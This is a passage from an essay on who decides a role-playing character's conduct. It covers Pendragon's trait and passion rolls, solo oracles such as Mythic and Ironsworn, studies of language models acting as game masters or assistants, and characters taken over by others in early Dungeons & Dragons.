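The game dropped alignment labels for whole peoples later, and for a different reason. Designer Keith Baker's 2004 Eberron setting had already loosened them by encouraging good members of supposedly evil peoples and evil members of supposedly good ones. In June 2020 the publisher, Wizards of the Coast, acknowledged that the game had portrayed orcs and drow in ways that recalled how people denigrate real ethnic groups. Corrections in December 2021 removed the suggested alignments for peoples that players could choose. A 2022 book of monsters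 added "typically" to the alignments of creatures such as demons, which left room for game masters to create exceptions.

The 2024 rules keep the nine alignments as brief statements of a character's outlook. If Ines writes "lawful good" for a fighter who robs his hosts, Tom and the others can tell her that it doesn't fit, but the fighter no longer loses a level under the rules. By contrast, Pendragon's designer had long before given knights scores for mercy and honesty that their players may have to roll against.

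## Dice that decide what a character does: traits and passions in Pendragon

Greg Stafford designed King Arthur Pendragon, a game about the knights of Arthur's Britain, and Chaosium published it in 1985. Like characters in many games, its knights have scores for strength and swordsmanship, but they also have scores for personality. A die roll can decide what a knight does, whereas under the old alignment rules a game master judged a character's conduct afterwards. For example, a player can announce that her knight is going to fight, then roll a die and learn that he is unwilling.

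The current rules, in Chaosium's *Traits & Passions*, list thirteen pairs of opposed traits: chaste and lustful, energetic and lazy, forgiving and vengeful, generous and selfish, honest and deceitful, just and arbitrary, merciful and cruel, modest and proud, prudent and reckless, spiritual and worldly, temperate and indulgent, trusting and suspicious, valorous and cowardly. The two scores in a pair always add up to 20, so a knight who becomes a point more merciful also becomes a point less cruel.

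A trait roll goes like this:

1. The player rolls a twenty-sided die against one trait of the pair. If the result is no higher than the score, the knight acts on that trait.
2. If the result is higher, she rolls against the opposite trait, and the knight acts on that one if the roll succeeds.
3. If both rolls fail, she decides what he does.

A roll equal to the trait's score is a critical success, and the knight acts strongly on that trait. A roll of 20 is normally a fumble, and he acts strongly on the opposite trait without a second roll.

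### Which trait comes first

Suppose Ines, who played the fighter Garrick, now plays a knight called Sir Madoc, with Tom as game master again. Madoc has Valorous 6 and Cowardly 14, which is a problem for a knight. A stranger in armour challenges him at a ford, and Tom asks for a roll.

If Ines tests Valorous first, Madoc stands his ground on a 6 or less, a 30% chance. If that roll fails, she rolls against Cowardly, which succeeds 70% of the time, so he backs away in 49% of all cases and Ines decides in the remaining 21%. If she tests Cowardly first, he backs away 70% of the time and stands his ground only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Ines again decides in the remaining 21%.

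Those figures ignore fumbles, which shift them by a few points:

| | Valorous first | Valorous first, with fumbles | Cowardly first | Cowardly first, with fumbles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madoc is brave | 30% | 33% | 9% | 13% |
| Madoc is cowardly | 49% | 51% | 70% | 71% |
| Ines decides | 21% | 16% | 21% | 16% |

So whoever chooses which trait to test first can more than double Madoc's chance of being brave without changing either score. In the sixth edition Ines chooses, because both scores are between 5 and 15. If one were 16 or higher, she would have to test that one first.

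Players of an earlier edition had no such rule. In *Confused about Trait rolls*, a thread on a Pendragon forum, Taliesin (2011) asked why a rulebook example has Sir Bors, who is famous for his purity and has Chaste 19, roll against Lustful when he meets a maiden in a forest. Darren Hill, a contributor to earlier editions, corrected a reply that the choice of trait affected only the flavour of the scene. He gave the example of a knight with Valorous 16, who turns coward 20% of the time if the game master calls for Cowardly first and 4% of the time if Valorous comes first. Stafford joined the thread and said he now thought it best to let the player choose unless one of the scores was 15 or more, which is almost the same as the current rule.

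### When a player has to roll

Most of the time nobody rolls, and the player decides what the knight does. This is usually the case with scores from 5 to 15, although the game master may always ask for a roll. A trait of 16 or more is "famous", and the knight is supposed to follow it without rolling. A player who wants him to act against it must first roll against the famous trait and fail. At 20 or above, the knight can't act against the trait unless something in the situation lowers the score.

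Much therefore depends on the game master, who decides when a situation calls for a roll. In Taliesin's thread, Stafford pleaded with game masters never to require a roll before a knight could act if he had no famous trait. He said that this practice, at its extreme, produced an "ugly robot game" full of frustrated players. But when Sir Dom (2013), in *Not too sure about how to use traits*, asked about the same rule, Stafford said that circumstances might require anyone to roll, and gave the example of three beautiful women in the wilderness who offer the knights food, water and sex. When Sir Dom asked whether that was a contradiction, Stafford agreed that it was, but preferred to call it an exception for occasions involving magic or exceptional people.

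Trait rolls can stop a player from acting in character, as a game master who calls himself Sir Pramalot reported. Merlin had revived one of his players' knights after a fight with a giant, and the knight was furious at being denied a glorious death. When Merlin warned the party not to leave a forest path, the player wanted his knight to step off it. The knight had a Reckless score of 16, but Sir Pramalot made the player roll anyway. The Reckless roll failed, the Prudent roll succeeded, and the knight stayed on the path. The player understandably hated this, since he was trying to do what his knight was known for. Sir Pramalot also realised that he would probably have let a less reckless knight, with a score of 15, leave the path without rolling.

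Stafford answered that it is wrong to demand a roll from a knight who is acting on a famous trait, though a game master can still impose one for a particular reason. The sixth edition's wording supports this. Without that rule, a knight with a high score would be less reliable than one with a middling score, because only the first would have to risk a roll.

Even a compulsory roll doesn't fully settle what a character does. Under the rules, success on Lustful denotes a feeling, not an action, so someone still has to decide how the character acts on it, just as Tom decided that Wren's failed climb tore the ivy. In Sir Dom's thread, players discussed a lustful knight whose host's wife flirts with him in front of the jealous host. One player thought it absurd to treat this like meeting a tavern maid in an empty barn, and wanted the game master to adjust the roll. Another said the knight might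 succeed on Lustful and merely flirt back.

Gnome Stew, in a review of the sixth edition's rulebook, complains that in the examples the game master usually fills this gap by telling the player exactly what her knight does, instead of asking her how that particular knight shows suspicion. The player then loses control to the game master as well as to the die, but a group could avoid this second loss without changing any rule.

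### Passions

A passion is a strong attachment or belief, such as Love (Family), Hate (Saxons) or loyalty to a lord. It has a score but no opposite, and it mainly helps a knight surpass himself. If a passion roll succeeds, the knight is inspired, and the player adds 5 to one skill or trait for as long as the situation lasts. If the roll exactly matches the passion's score, the player adds 10 instead.

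Suppose raiders threaten Madoc's brother, and Madoc has Love (Family) 12. Ines has a 60% chance of inspiring him. If she succeeds, she can put an ordinary bonus of 5 into Valorous while he defends his brother, which makes his scores Valorous 11 and Cowardly 9. Ignoring fumbles, his chance of being brave when she tests Valorous first then rises from 30% to 55%.

If the roll fails, Madoc has a crisis and Ines rolls against the same passion again. This time success is bad, because the more Madoc loves his family, the harder he takes it. An ordinary success makes him melancholy, so he weeps and mopes and loses 5 from all his skills and passions. An exact match drives him mad. Over both rolls, Ines's appeal to his love has about a 22% chance of ending in melancholy and a 2% chance of madness. A mad knight runs off into the wilderness, and Ines has to give Tom the character sheet. Tom may change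 any of the scores before he gives it back.

With a passion of 15 or less, the player can usually decline to roll when the game master offers the chance. At 16 or more, she must roll when her knight meets the object of the passion, and the knight acts on the passion if the roll succeeds. The game master can also assign new passions, such as a hatred justified by the murder of the knight's family, but needs the player's agreement to make a knight fall in love as a plot device.

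Other players can influence a knight's conduct too. In one of Chaosium's examples, Dame Cwenhild is boasting at a feast whose host likes to fight boasters, and Sir Clarion tries to stop her by rolling his Modest 13 against her Proud 14. The higher successful roll wins, but a roll that exactly matches the trait's value beats any ordinary success. Clarion has a 39% chance of silencing her, and she has a 47% chance of carrying on. Otherwise they tie or both fail. If Clarion loses, he may end up boasting as well. The winning trait settles what Cwenhild does, unlike under the manipulation rules in Apocalypse World.

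### How conduct moves the scores

A knight's scores change with what he does. When he acts on a trait in a way that matters to the story, the game master can award a check, a mark beside the trait on his sheet, even without a roll. In Chaosium's *The Game System*, Sir Avalloc assures his lady that his love has never been so deep, without mentioning his recent obsession with another woman, and the game master gives him a check for Deceitful. A critical success on a trait roll always earns a check.

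Under the rules in Chaosium's *The Winter Phase*, the player rolls a twenty-sided die once for each checked trait at the end of the adventure. The trait goes up a point if the roll is higher than its current score. If Madoc earned a check for a brave deed, his Valorous of 6 would rise 70% of the time, while a check for a cowardly act would raise his Cowardly of 14 only 30% of the time.

The procedure is the same whether the player or the die decides what a character does. If Ines decides that Madoc will face the stranger at the ford, Tom may give him a check for Valorous, and a successful winter roll raises his chance of being brave next time from 30% to 35%. If the die makes him run, Tom may give him a check for Cowardly, and Ines could find it harder to make him brave next year because of something she never chose. Because Tom decides when to give checks, he also helps shape Madoc's character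 over time.

Each winter, Ines can move any of Madoc's traits by one point through training. This is enough to cancel a rise from one check, but she gives up that year's training in skills. Training alone would take Madoc from Valorous 6 to 16 in ten winters. She would then have to fail a Valorous roll before he could run away.

Players often want high scores despite this. Famous traits bring Glory, the game's measure of renown, and a knight with 16 or more in all six virtues of his religion gets a further bonus. Christian virtues include chastity and modesty, and pagan ones include lust and pride. Appelcline writes in *100 Best Games* that these rewards encourage players to behave like knights and create conflict between the cultures of Arthur's Britain. The rewards also lead players to give up some freedom. Stafford described this to Sir Pramalot as a bargain in which a knight who collects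 Glory for a trait must act as his scores and the dice require.

### Why Stafford wanted it

The rules grew out of Stafford's reading of *Le Morte d'Arthur*, Thomas Malory's fifteenth-century version of the legends. *Pendragon Design Journal #1*, by the game's line editor David Larkins (2021), reproduces notes from the margins of Stafford's copy, including "Lancelot fumbles Energetic" and "Mark gets a passion". Malory's knights are brave and courteous, and then throw everything away over a love affair or an old feud. Stafford wanted players to go through the same thing. In a panel discussion quoted in *Greg Stafford Le Morte Darthur and Arthur as Myth* (creativehum, 2019), he said he wanted to make the mythology come alive, and that chivalry had to reward a knight in play or there would be no reason to include it.

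Another reason Chaosium gives for the scores is that they provide guidelines for playing knights "who may be quite different from the Player". Many of Fine's gamers played themselves at least some of the time. A cautious player with a reckless knight will keep finding sensible reasons for him to stay at home, but if he has a score of 16 in Reckless, she must roll before he can stay. In Traveller, the dice didn't determine a character's temperament, so the player decided it.

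Larkins defends rules of this kind more generally in EN World's *Game Mechanics And Player Agency*. Most players, he argues, would never volunteer to attack a friend in a blind rage or flee screaming from a horror, yet such moments are often the ones a group remembers. A game master who ordered a character to do these things would look biased, and a rule avoids that. This last argument works best when the rule leaves the game master little discretion, and Pendragon's leaves a good deal. Under the sixth edition's rules, though, everyone rolls in the open, except for some secret skill rolls, so that nobody is tempted to alter results as Fine's referees did.

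Stafford worked on this edition until he died in 2018. According to Larkins (2021), in *Pendragon Design Journal #4*, Stafford hardly changed the traits beyond explaining more clearly when to roll. Passions changed more. They now fall into four groups, and the scores in each group can't total more than 40. An ordinary success now adds 5 and a critical success 10, half what they added before. The penalties for failure now depend on the passion's score, so a weak passion rarely leads to madness. Stafford hoped players would concentrate on a few passions that defined their knights and would risk rolling even on the weaker ones.

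### Rolling for success and rolling for choice

Nadia decided that Wren would try to climb the wall, then rolled to see whether Wren succeeded. In Pendragon, Tom could have asked for a Prudent or Reckless roll first, and that roll might have determined whether Wren tried at all.

Dormans's 2006 article *On the Role of the Die* helps to explain why players react so differently to these two rolls. He observes that in many role-playing games dice represent actions whose outcome is uncertain. He thinks dice matter mainly because the player can partly control the chance they add, by choosing a good weapon or a clever plan. This control contributes to agency, which he defines, following the scholar Janet Murray, as the satisfying power to act meaningfully and see the results of one's choices. Dormans does not discuss rolls that decide what a character does, but his account suggests that they are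 unusual because they can take that choice away from the player, while a roll for success shows her the result of a choice she made, even if the result is bad.

Even then, Pendragon leaves the player some control, since she can choose which trait to roll first and has had years to adjust the scores. But she controls only the odds, much like the player of a character who is climbing, and here what the character does depends on the roll.

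Hill drew a similar line within Pendragon, between behaviour rolls and challenges. A behaviour roll might decide whether a knight spares a bandit, and failing it just means the knight may act differently. In a challenge, such as staying awake under a sorcerer's enchantment, the knight is attempting something, and the trait works like a skill. Courage can be hard to assign to either kind. Under the current rules, a knight who wants to attack certain frightening beasts must first succeed on Valorous. If he fails, he hesitates for a round of combat and may try again, and if he fumbles, he flees. Against a beast that takes 5 off the score, Madoc would have Valorous 1, giving him a 5% chance of attacking each round, a 5% chance of fleeing and a 90% chance of hesitating. Ines has chosen the attack, so when Madoc hesitates or flees, he is failing to carry out her choice.

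### The player's objection

Many players think their character's decisions are the one thing in the game that belongs to them. In *See Page XX*, a column he wrote between 2004 and 2007, the designer Robin D. Laws (2020) reports that a vocal part of the hobby rejects any rule that takes those decisions away, including Pendragon's traits. These players accept a character's death more readily than his being talked into something as trivial as wearing a ridiculous hat.

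Laws explains this by the appeal of power fantasy. Few players have suffered the kind of injury an ogre inflicts, but everyone has been embarrassed, so embarrassment feels more real even though it is the smaller misfortune. He also speculates that role-playing attracts people who are uneasy about the gap between thought and feeling, a suggestion he expected to annoy his readers. But a player without that unease could still object. Ines, for example, may reasonably ask what she is there to do if the dice choose for Madoc.

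Laws replies more convincingly that people do not fully choose their conduct either. He writes that it is human to do one thing while knowing one ought to do another. Chaosium similarly compares trait rolls to the common experience of acting without thinking. A knight who sometimes acts against his player's judgment is more like a person than one who always does what she thinks best.

This is a good defence of characters who lose control of themselves, but it doesn't show that the moment should depend on a die roll. Ines could decide that Madoc's nerve breaks at the ford, just as a novelist could. The comparison with real people is also incomplete. Someone who loses her temper acts on an impulse of her own, whereas Madoc's fear comes from a number that Ines, Tom and earlier rolls have all helped to set. With the die, Ines doesn't know beforehand whether Madoc will stand, so his cowardice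 can surprise her, which it couldn't if she had chosen it.

Some groups let players overrule the dice in exchange for a lower trait. One game master in Taliesin's thread allowed a player to defy the dice if the knight immediately lost a point from the trait he was defying. By 2013 Stafford had become stricter. He told Sir Dom that if a player refused to act in line with a famous trait, he would now let the choice stand but cut the trait to 14, so the knight would no longer be famous for it.

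## Playing without a game master: Mythic, Ironsworn and language models

In Pendragon, a game master can hold a player to the results of dice rolls about her knight. Someone who plays alone has no game master to do this, or to say who is waiting behind a door. Many solo players instead use an oracle, a table or procedure for answering questions about the fiction with a random roll. The player asks a yes-or-no question, judges how likely "yes" is, rolls, and works out what the answer means for the story. Mike (2025), in *Use an Oracle Die*, advises players to decide what each result will mean before they roll, even if only in their heads. A player who decides after seeing the die can talk herself into almost any answer.

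### Odds, chaos and random events

Tana Pigeon published the first version of Mythic in 2003 and the second edition of the Mythic Game Master Emulator in 2023. Rolling Alone's *Rolling Without a GM* calls it arguably the most influential framework in solo role-playing. Mythic works alongside other games, so Wren's climbing would still depend on a Dungeons & Dragons roll, and it would replace only Tom.

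For each question, the player picks one of nine levels of odds and rolls two ten-sided dice to get a number from 1 to 100. The answer is yes if the roll is no higher than the number on Mythic's Fate Chart. That number depends on the chosen odds and the chaos factor, a score from 1 to 9 that starts at 5. The table shows the chances of a yes at a chaos factor of 5, from Chicago by Night's *Fate Chart*, a fan adaptation. It also shows the simpler odds from *Ironsworn* (Tomkin, 2018), a fantasy game that people can play alone, in a small group or with a game master.

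| Odds in Mythic | Chance of yes | Odds in Ironsworn | Chance of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 90% | Almost certain | 90% |
| Nearly certain | 85% | | |
| Very likely | 75% | Likely | 75% |
| Likely | 65% | | |
| 50/50 | 50% | 50/50 | 50% |
| Unlikely | 35% | | |
| Very unlikely | 25% | Unlikely | 25% |
| Nearly impossible | 15% | | |
| Impossible | 10% | Small chance | 10% |

At this chaos factor, even an event labelled "impossible" happens one time in ten. About one Mythic answer in five is exceptional, meaning stronger than a plain yes or no. If Nadia asks whether a door is locked, an exceptional yes might mean that someone has bricked it up.

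After each scene, the player lowers the chaos factor by one if the characters were in control and raises it by one if they weren't. A higher factor makes "yes" more likely, so the wording of a question matters. *Mythic Notes*, a set of notes on the rules, suggests asking about things that would make the game more fun. "Has the guard seen Wren?" works better than "Is Wren still hidden?", which would make Wren safer as events got out of hand.

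The chaos factor also affects whole scenes. The player decides what she expects to happen next and rolls a ten-sided die. If the result is above the chaos factor, the scene begins as she expected. Otherwise it begins with something changed, or a different scene interrupts it. Chicago by Night's *Scene Mechanics* lists possible changes, such as adding a character or removing an object. At a factor of 5, half of all scenes differ from what she expected.

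A question can also set off a random event unrelated to the answer. This happens when both dice show the same digit and that digit is no higher than the chaos factor. At a chaos factor of 5, rolls of 11, 22, 33, 44 and 55 trigger an event, a 5% chance. The player then rolls for the kind of event. In the second edition's table, which *Mythic GME MCP Server* (dcm31) reproduces, 40% of events introduce or involve a non-player character and 15% are directly good or bad for the player's own character. Two random words from another table suggest what happens.

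Ironsworn has no chaos factor. Any roll with two matching digits, a one-in-ten chance, means an extreme result or a twist. *Ask the Oracle*, from its science-fiction successor Starforged, uses the same percentages, but low rolls mean yes. The player may also choose an answer without rolling, or roll for a two-word prompt. In an example from Celestial Isle's *Ironland Oracles*, a player looking for the thief of a sacred object gets "Leave mysticism" and decides to suspect a travelling mystic.

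### Wren without Tom

Suppose Tom is away and Nadia plays Wren alone, using Mythic with the chaos factor at 5. Wren wants to sell a stolen silver cup to Marek, an old smuggler. Nadia has decided that Marek taught Wren to climb at the harbour and is the only person Wren trusts.

| Nadia's question | Nadia's odds | The dice and the chart | Nadia's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Marek at home? | Likely (65%) | 48: yes | He is mending a net by the stove |
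| Is he alone? | 50/50 | 82: no | A sergeant of the city watch is drinking with him |
| Does the sergeant recognise Wren? | Unlikely (35%) | 33: yes, and a random event | He stands up and uses her name |
| Did Marek tell him she was coming? | Very unlikely (25%) | 19: yes | Marek won't look at her |
| Is this the first time Marek has informed on her? | Likely (65%) | 90: no | He has done it since she was a child |

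The third roll sets off the random event because both dice show a 3. Nadia rolls 74 on the event table, which means something bad for Wren. She gets the words "Befriend" and "Pain", a pair that dcm31 uses in a sample result. Neither word refers to Marek, and she had never doubted him before, but he is the only friend in the room, so she asks the fourth question.

Mythic supplied the percentages, the kind of event and two words, and the dice selected among them. Nadia invented Marek, the sergeant and the possibility of betrayal. Her odds mattered as much as her questions. By choosing "very unlikely", she allowed a small chance that Marek would betray Wren, and a 19 meant yes. If she had chosen "impossible", the same roll would have meant no, and Marek would still be Wren's friend.

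Nadia didn't want the last two answers, which had only about a 9% chance of coming up together (0.25 × 0.35). She had imagined Wren's childhood at the harbour fondly, but now Marek was selling information about Wren throughout it. Nadia decided that he did it to stay out of prison, and that Wren will stop telling anyone where she is going. The rolls forced Nadia to revise Wren's past, but she chose Wren's new wariness, since Wren could have forgiven him. For any of this to count in the group's game, Tom and the others still have to accept it.

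Solo rules differ on how directly an oracle can decide what the player's own character does or knows. Chicago by Night tells players not to ask the oracle about their characters' actions, which have their own dice rolls. Tomkin's sample questions include "Do I drop my sword?" and "Do I know the way?", so a roll can settle either. Tomkin also provides a table of possible consequences of a failed action. Four results in a hundred force the character to act against her best intentions, much as a trait roll can in Pendragon, but here the player decides how she does so.

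### Does a solo player share authorship?

One view is that Nadia is the only author and Mythic is her tool, just as a novelist who draws a tarot card when she is stuck is still the only author of her book. Pigeon's account in Thomson's *Interview with Tana Pigeon of Mythic GM Emulator* supports this. She describes a system that filters her own creative expectations through yes-or-no answers. In *Mythic Game Master Emulator Second Edition*, Word Mill Games likewise tells players that their expectations and interpretations guide everything. Tomkin goes further and advises players to skip the roll if a good answer leaps to mind, because too many rolls can make a story feel "disconnected and incoherent".

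The other view emphasises what the player gives up. Fari RPGs' *The Oracles* introduces its question roll as a way "to disclaim decision-making". Rolling Alone acknowledges that the solo player must be actor, director and editor, but still calls Mythic a collaborator and values stories that seem to come from something beyond the player. Pigeon's favourite solo game began with an unexceptional woman inheriting her uncle's estate, moved through forbidden books and possession, and ended with her heroic self-sacrifice. Pigeon would never have imagined those turns at the start.

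Surprise alone doesn't seem enough to make an oracle an author. People's own dreams surprise them, and Nadia was shocked by a betrayal she had thought of herself. The duty to honour the roll is a better argument, because it makes her accept something she would have refused. But she owes that duty only to herself, and it mainly serves to make the surprise possible. The others at Tom's table could object if she changed a result, but when she plays alone she can roll again whenever she likes. Baker's principle doesn't apply here, because it needs a group whose members can refuse each other's proposals. Rolling Alone reports that Mythic's own book lets players reroll or ignore a pair of words that is too obscure.

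The people who wrote the oracle have a better claim to authorship than the oracle itself. *No Gods, No Masters*, an essay on games without a game master, begins its practical part by separating the responsibilities that usually go with the role. In Polaris, other players take these over. In solo play, Nadia takes on most of them, and a designer has handled a few in advance. Designers contribute more to a character when their prompts are more specific. Pigeon contributed only a little to Wren, because "Befriend" and "Pain" could fit anyone's story.

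### A vampire who has to forget

In Tim Hutchings's Thousand Year Old Vampire, the player writes the life of one vampire over the centuries. Prompts determine what kind of thing happens to him, and the rules require her to delete parts of him. According to hawkeyefan, a player on the EN World forum, the player finds the next prompt by rolling a ten-sided die, subtracting the roll of a six-sided die and moving by the difference. This takes her forward two places on average, though a quarter of rolls send her back.

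*Quick Guide*, a summary of the rules, sets out how the vampire remembers:

1. Most prompts produce an Experience, a short description of one event.
2. Up to three related Experiences form a Memory.
3. The vampire can hold five Memories at once.
4. If a new Experience fits none of them, the player must give up a Memory to make room. The vampire forgets it, or she moves it to his Diary.

The vampire can therefore keep at most fifteen Experiences in mind, and fewer if they don't group neatly. The Diary holds only a few more Memories, and he can lose it. *Thousand Year Old Vampire* (2022), a blog post about the game, repeats the book's advice to play on a computer because the game involves so much crossing out and erasing.

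Space-Biff!'s *One Thousand Years of Solitude* (2020) follows a vampire named Qalidurut, an archer who lost his bow hand in battle. After people in Egypt discovered that he was preying on them, he fled to sea and spent decades charting the stars. When settlers reached his desert island, he stowed away on a ship that was later wrecked. Losing his memories of happy solitude drove him mad. The player had to work out who Qalidurut had become without something the player had already written, whereas players in the Traveller examples had to explain results that the dice had added.

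The player has to give up a Memory but chooses which one. She still remembers what the vampire has forgotten, so she has to write as if she didn't, a solitary version of the pretended ignorance that Fine described. Sometimes she invents part of the vampire's past only as something he has lost. When a player asked Hutchings whether a prompt about a lost possession required crossing out something the vampire owned, he replied that the player could make up an object lost long ago, and suggested a mother's amethyst pendant, now worn by a young queen.

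Hutchings has a stronger claim to share authorship than Pigeon does, because he wrote the situations, decided the character would be a vampire and built forgetting into the rules. But he never knew about Qalidurut, and the player wrote every sentence of the character's life.

### A language model as game master

The player has to interpret an oracle's answer. A language model, a program that generates text in reply to what people write, can do the interpreting too. Jørgensen, Tharmabalan and colleagues (2025) built two versions of a solo game called ChatRPG and compared them in *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences*.

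The first, static version gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a set of instructions and the conversation so far each time the player acted. All eight people who tried it wanted to play again. But the number of enemies or items could change without explanation, and the game sometimes lost track of something a character had just picked up.

The second version is agentic, meaning the model works in steps and can call software tools. It divides the game master's work between two parts, the Narrator and the Archivist. The Narrator writes what the player reads and uses tools to handle wounds, healing and fights. In a fight, it rates each side's chance of hitting and the severity of the damage, so it sets the odds as Tom does when he picks a target number. The Archivist keeps records of characters and places, including descriptions and health.

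Twelve people, eleven of them men, then played both versions. The average rating for story coherence rose from 1.00 with the first version to 2.25 with the second, and the rating for players' sense of mastery rose from 0.68 to 2.33. The second version did significantly better on nine of fourteen measures. Autonomy also rose, but not significantly, and with so few players the study could have missed a real improvement. The study didn't compare either program with a human game master or an oracle.

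The interviews give more detail about who controlled the character. One player wanted to kick a ball, and the first version made the character trip. Tom made Wren fall only after a failed roll, but the model added a failure to an action that seemed to need no roll. Players also found the first version too willing to accept whatever they tried. One said he was guiding the game master in that version, while the game master guided him in the second. The second version was better at following complicated intentions, such as a player's plan to betray his pirate crew and keep the treasure.

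People still chose the setting, described their characters and decided what to attempt. But OpenAI's content filters interrupted some fights, so a company outside the game could also limit what a character did.

### A chatbot at a human table

In *Co-Creativity at the Table*, Dodd and Brown (2026) analysed three seasons of Adventure AI, a small Dungeons & Dragons podcast, from 2023, 2024 and 2025. The group named ChatGPT "Alex the Language Lord" and used it as an assistant to plan adventures and create characters, while a human remained Dungeon Master.

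ChatGPT supplied much of what a player normally invents, including characters' backstories and some of their abilities. In the first season, the group generally accepted its first suggestions, so ChatGPT wrote the characters with very little human input. Twice during play, the group asked it for verses that a player's character was performing in the story. In the 2025 season, ChatGPT also chose each character's role in a heist, and the players learned those roles only at the end.

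The Dungeon Master supplied the first season's premise, chose among ChatGPT's ideas and made all the rulings. He also had to correct ChatGPT when it gave characters abilities that Dungeons & Dragons doesn't allow, and to restrict a magic staff it had invented with unlimited uses. In later seasons, the players and the Dungeon Master edited more, reworded their requests and told ChatGPT which suggestions they had accepted.

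The players complained most strongly about two endings that ChatGPT had written. In the first season, they reached the villain, also called Alex, and found that rival adventurers seemed to have already defeated him. It was a trick, and Alex got up and crushed the players in a nearly unwinnable challenge. The 2024 adventure turned out to centre on an antagonist, and one player joked about whether it was worse for the whole party to die or "to find out you're an NPC" (a non-player character). Dodd and Brown counted fifteen concerns about players' agency in the first season, eight in the second season they studied and none in the third. The model had improved by then, but the group had also learned how to use it and was playing a different kind of story, so the counts can't show which change helped.

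The first season used GPT-3.5 and ChatRPG used GPT-4, both now several generations old. Some early failures, such as changing a character's pronouns or class, happened because the model lost track of the conversation, and Dodd and Brown didn't find them in later seasons. But better memory alone wouldn't teach a model which decisions players regard as theirs.

The group often treated ChatGPT as the author of its ideas. Players blamed it for weak riddles, even though the Dungeon Master had chosen to use them. The Dungeon Master allowed negotiation as a defence against mind control because the model had suggested it, though he said he normally wouldn't. He was responsible for both decisions because he could have rejected the model's suggestions.

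A language model can also be combined with an oracle, as in dcm31's software, which lets the model roll on Mythic's tables and keep track of the chaos factor, the characters and the unfinished plots. A roll could stop an agreeable model from simply giving the player what she wants. But if the model also asked the questions, set the odds and interpreted the answers, it would be doing almost everything that Nadia did at Marek's house, and she would decide only how Wren responds.

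## When someone else takes over a character

When Gary Gygax left TSR, the publisher of Dungeons & Dragons, in 1985, his wizard Mordenkainen stayed with the company. Gygax had played the character since about January 1973, at first in a campaign run by his friend Rob Kuntz. According to *Creative origins of Mordenkainen*, an article in the fan encyclopedia Great Library of Greyhawk, Gygax lost creative control of the name and the character, and TSR and later Wizards of the Coast developed the wizard without him. His settlement with TSR let him keep the anagrams of his own name, so he could still use Yrag ("Gary" backwards), a fighter he had created for the same campaign just before Mordenkainen.

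Gygax also went on playing Mordenkainen now and then, and the private and published versions came to differ. In his campaign, the Circle of Eight was made up of his own characters, including fighters, a cleric and a dwarf. Gygax recalled that the novel version added other players' characters, and TSR eventually made the Circle a cabal of wizards led by Mordenkainen. Gygax pictured Mordenkainen with bushy hair and a long moustache. In 1999 the artist Todd Lockwood painted him bald, using a fellow illustrator as the model, and an official magazine later explained that Mordenkainen had shaved his head. But the published wizard still pursued the aim Gygax had given him at twelfth level, to keep the balance of power in his part of the world.

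Gygax said little about what others did with Mordenkainen. He wrote that two products of the early 1990s had taken Greyhawk, the character's world, in a direction he would not have chosen, and that he had paid no attention to it afterwards. He saw no point in criticising the products. He was blunter about the scores that TSR printed for Mordenkainen in 1980, while he was still at the company, calling them "quite fallacious". He had refused to give his colleague Brian Blume the real ones, so Blume made some up.

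### Robilar and his double

Kuntz had his own character in Gygax's campaign, a fighter named Robilar. Kuntz rolled up the character on Gygax's kitchen table in late 1972, for the second session ever played of the game that became Dungeons & Dragons. According to Great Library of Greyhawk's *Robilar*, Gygax suggested the name, which came from a minor character in a novella he was writing. Kuntz often played alone with Gygax, and in one of these adventures Robilar wrecked the Temple of Elemental Evil, a dungeon Gygax was proud of, and freed the demoness held inside it. Gygax sent an army after Robilar, who had to abandon his castle.

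TSR took over the published Robilar too. In a storyline that Great Library of Greyhawk dates to 1991, the wizard Rary betrayed the Circle of Eight and killed two of its members, and Robilar helped destroy the clones that would have brought them back. Kuntz was not at TSR and had no say in this, though in *Interview with Rob Kuntz* (2024) he recalls trying to keep the copyright of one of his dungeons. He objected that Robilar would never turn on his old companion Mordenkainen.

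Some fans proposed that the traitor was only a clone. Kuntz also suggested in print that a clone or evil twin had taken over Robilar's life while the real Robilar was away on a distant plane. In his 1997 email *Re: Robilar out of the ashes?*, he counted "the Robilar one" among the great concepts that TSR was likely to neglect, and signed it "Robilar".

In 2007 an official adventure, *Expedition to the Ruins of Greyhawk*, adopted much of this. In the book, a magical orb had swapped Robilar with Bilarro, an evil double from a parallel world, and Bilarro had committed the betrayal. Erik Mona, one of the book's three authors, explained in the forum thread *[Greyhawk] Rary* that the double was largely "a nod to Robert J. Kuntz's views on his own character".

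Kuntz later published his own account. Three Line Studio's *Latest Release* (2023) advertises *The Return of Robilar* as the work of the character's "original author", with Robilar's "true coat-of-arms". Kuntz's version has a green dragon on a grey field instead of the published version's gold. In *On Robilar, Part 1*, Leonard (2024) pieced together a biography from the official books and presumed from the start that Kuntz's Robilar and the published one were "different animals altogether".

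### Filling in at the table

Most handovers happen within one group. Suppose Nadia can't come one Friday, so Ines plays Nadia's character, Wren, as well as her own. Many groups limit a substitute to actions that won't change the character much. Ines can have Wren fight, climb and pick locks, but she shouldn't spend Wren's savings or needlessly risk Wren's life.

That limit is hard to keep because even a small choice can change a character. A friendly innkeeper asks where the party is heading, and Ines, speaking as Wren, tells him. The next morning the city watch is waiting at the bridge. When Nadia hears about it, she says Wren would never have told him.

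If Nadia moves away for good, Tom may keep Wren in the campaign as a non-player character. He then decides what Wren thinks as well as what happens to her. Gygax agreed to a similar arrangement in advance. In posts collected in *Gary's Player Characters* (2021), he says he "retired" most of his high-level characters for the Dungeon Master to use, and took them back himself on special occasions. His family was not always as careful about consent. Gygax recalled that his son Luke, who played an elf named Melf, resented being duped over a scene Gygax had played out.

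Characters also pass from game masters to players. Bigby was an evil magician in Kuntz's dungeon when Gygax's character Mordenkainen met him and put a charm spell on him. Gygax had Mordenkainen lecture Bigby, share treasure with him and gradually persuade him to become neutral. Once Kuntz judged that Bigby had become a loyal follower, Gygax rolled new scores for him and played him from then on.

A Traveller referee who reuses a character killed during creation has to alter the record slightly, because the last roll on it was fatal. The record provides a career and a set of skills, but nobody has played the character yet, so the referee has to invent a personality unless the player already did.

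In Ars Magica, a 1987 game about wizards in medieval Europe, players share some characters by design. Each player usually has her own wizard, but the group owns the "grogs", the guards and servants who live with the wizards. Whoever is free plays the grog that a scene needs. A gatekeeper could be gloomy in one session and a practical joker in the next because a different person is playing him, and no single player can claim that the others have got him wrong. Traits listed on his character sheet, such as bravery and loyalty, can help keep him consistent, but the group mostly relies on remembering what he was like last time.

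### One sheet at twenty tables

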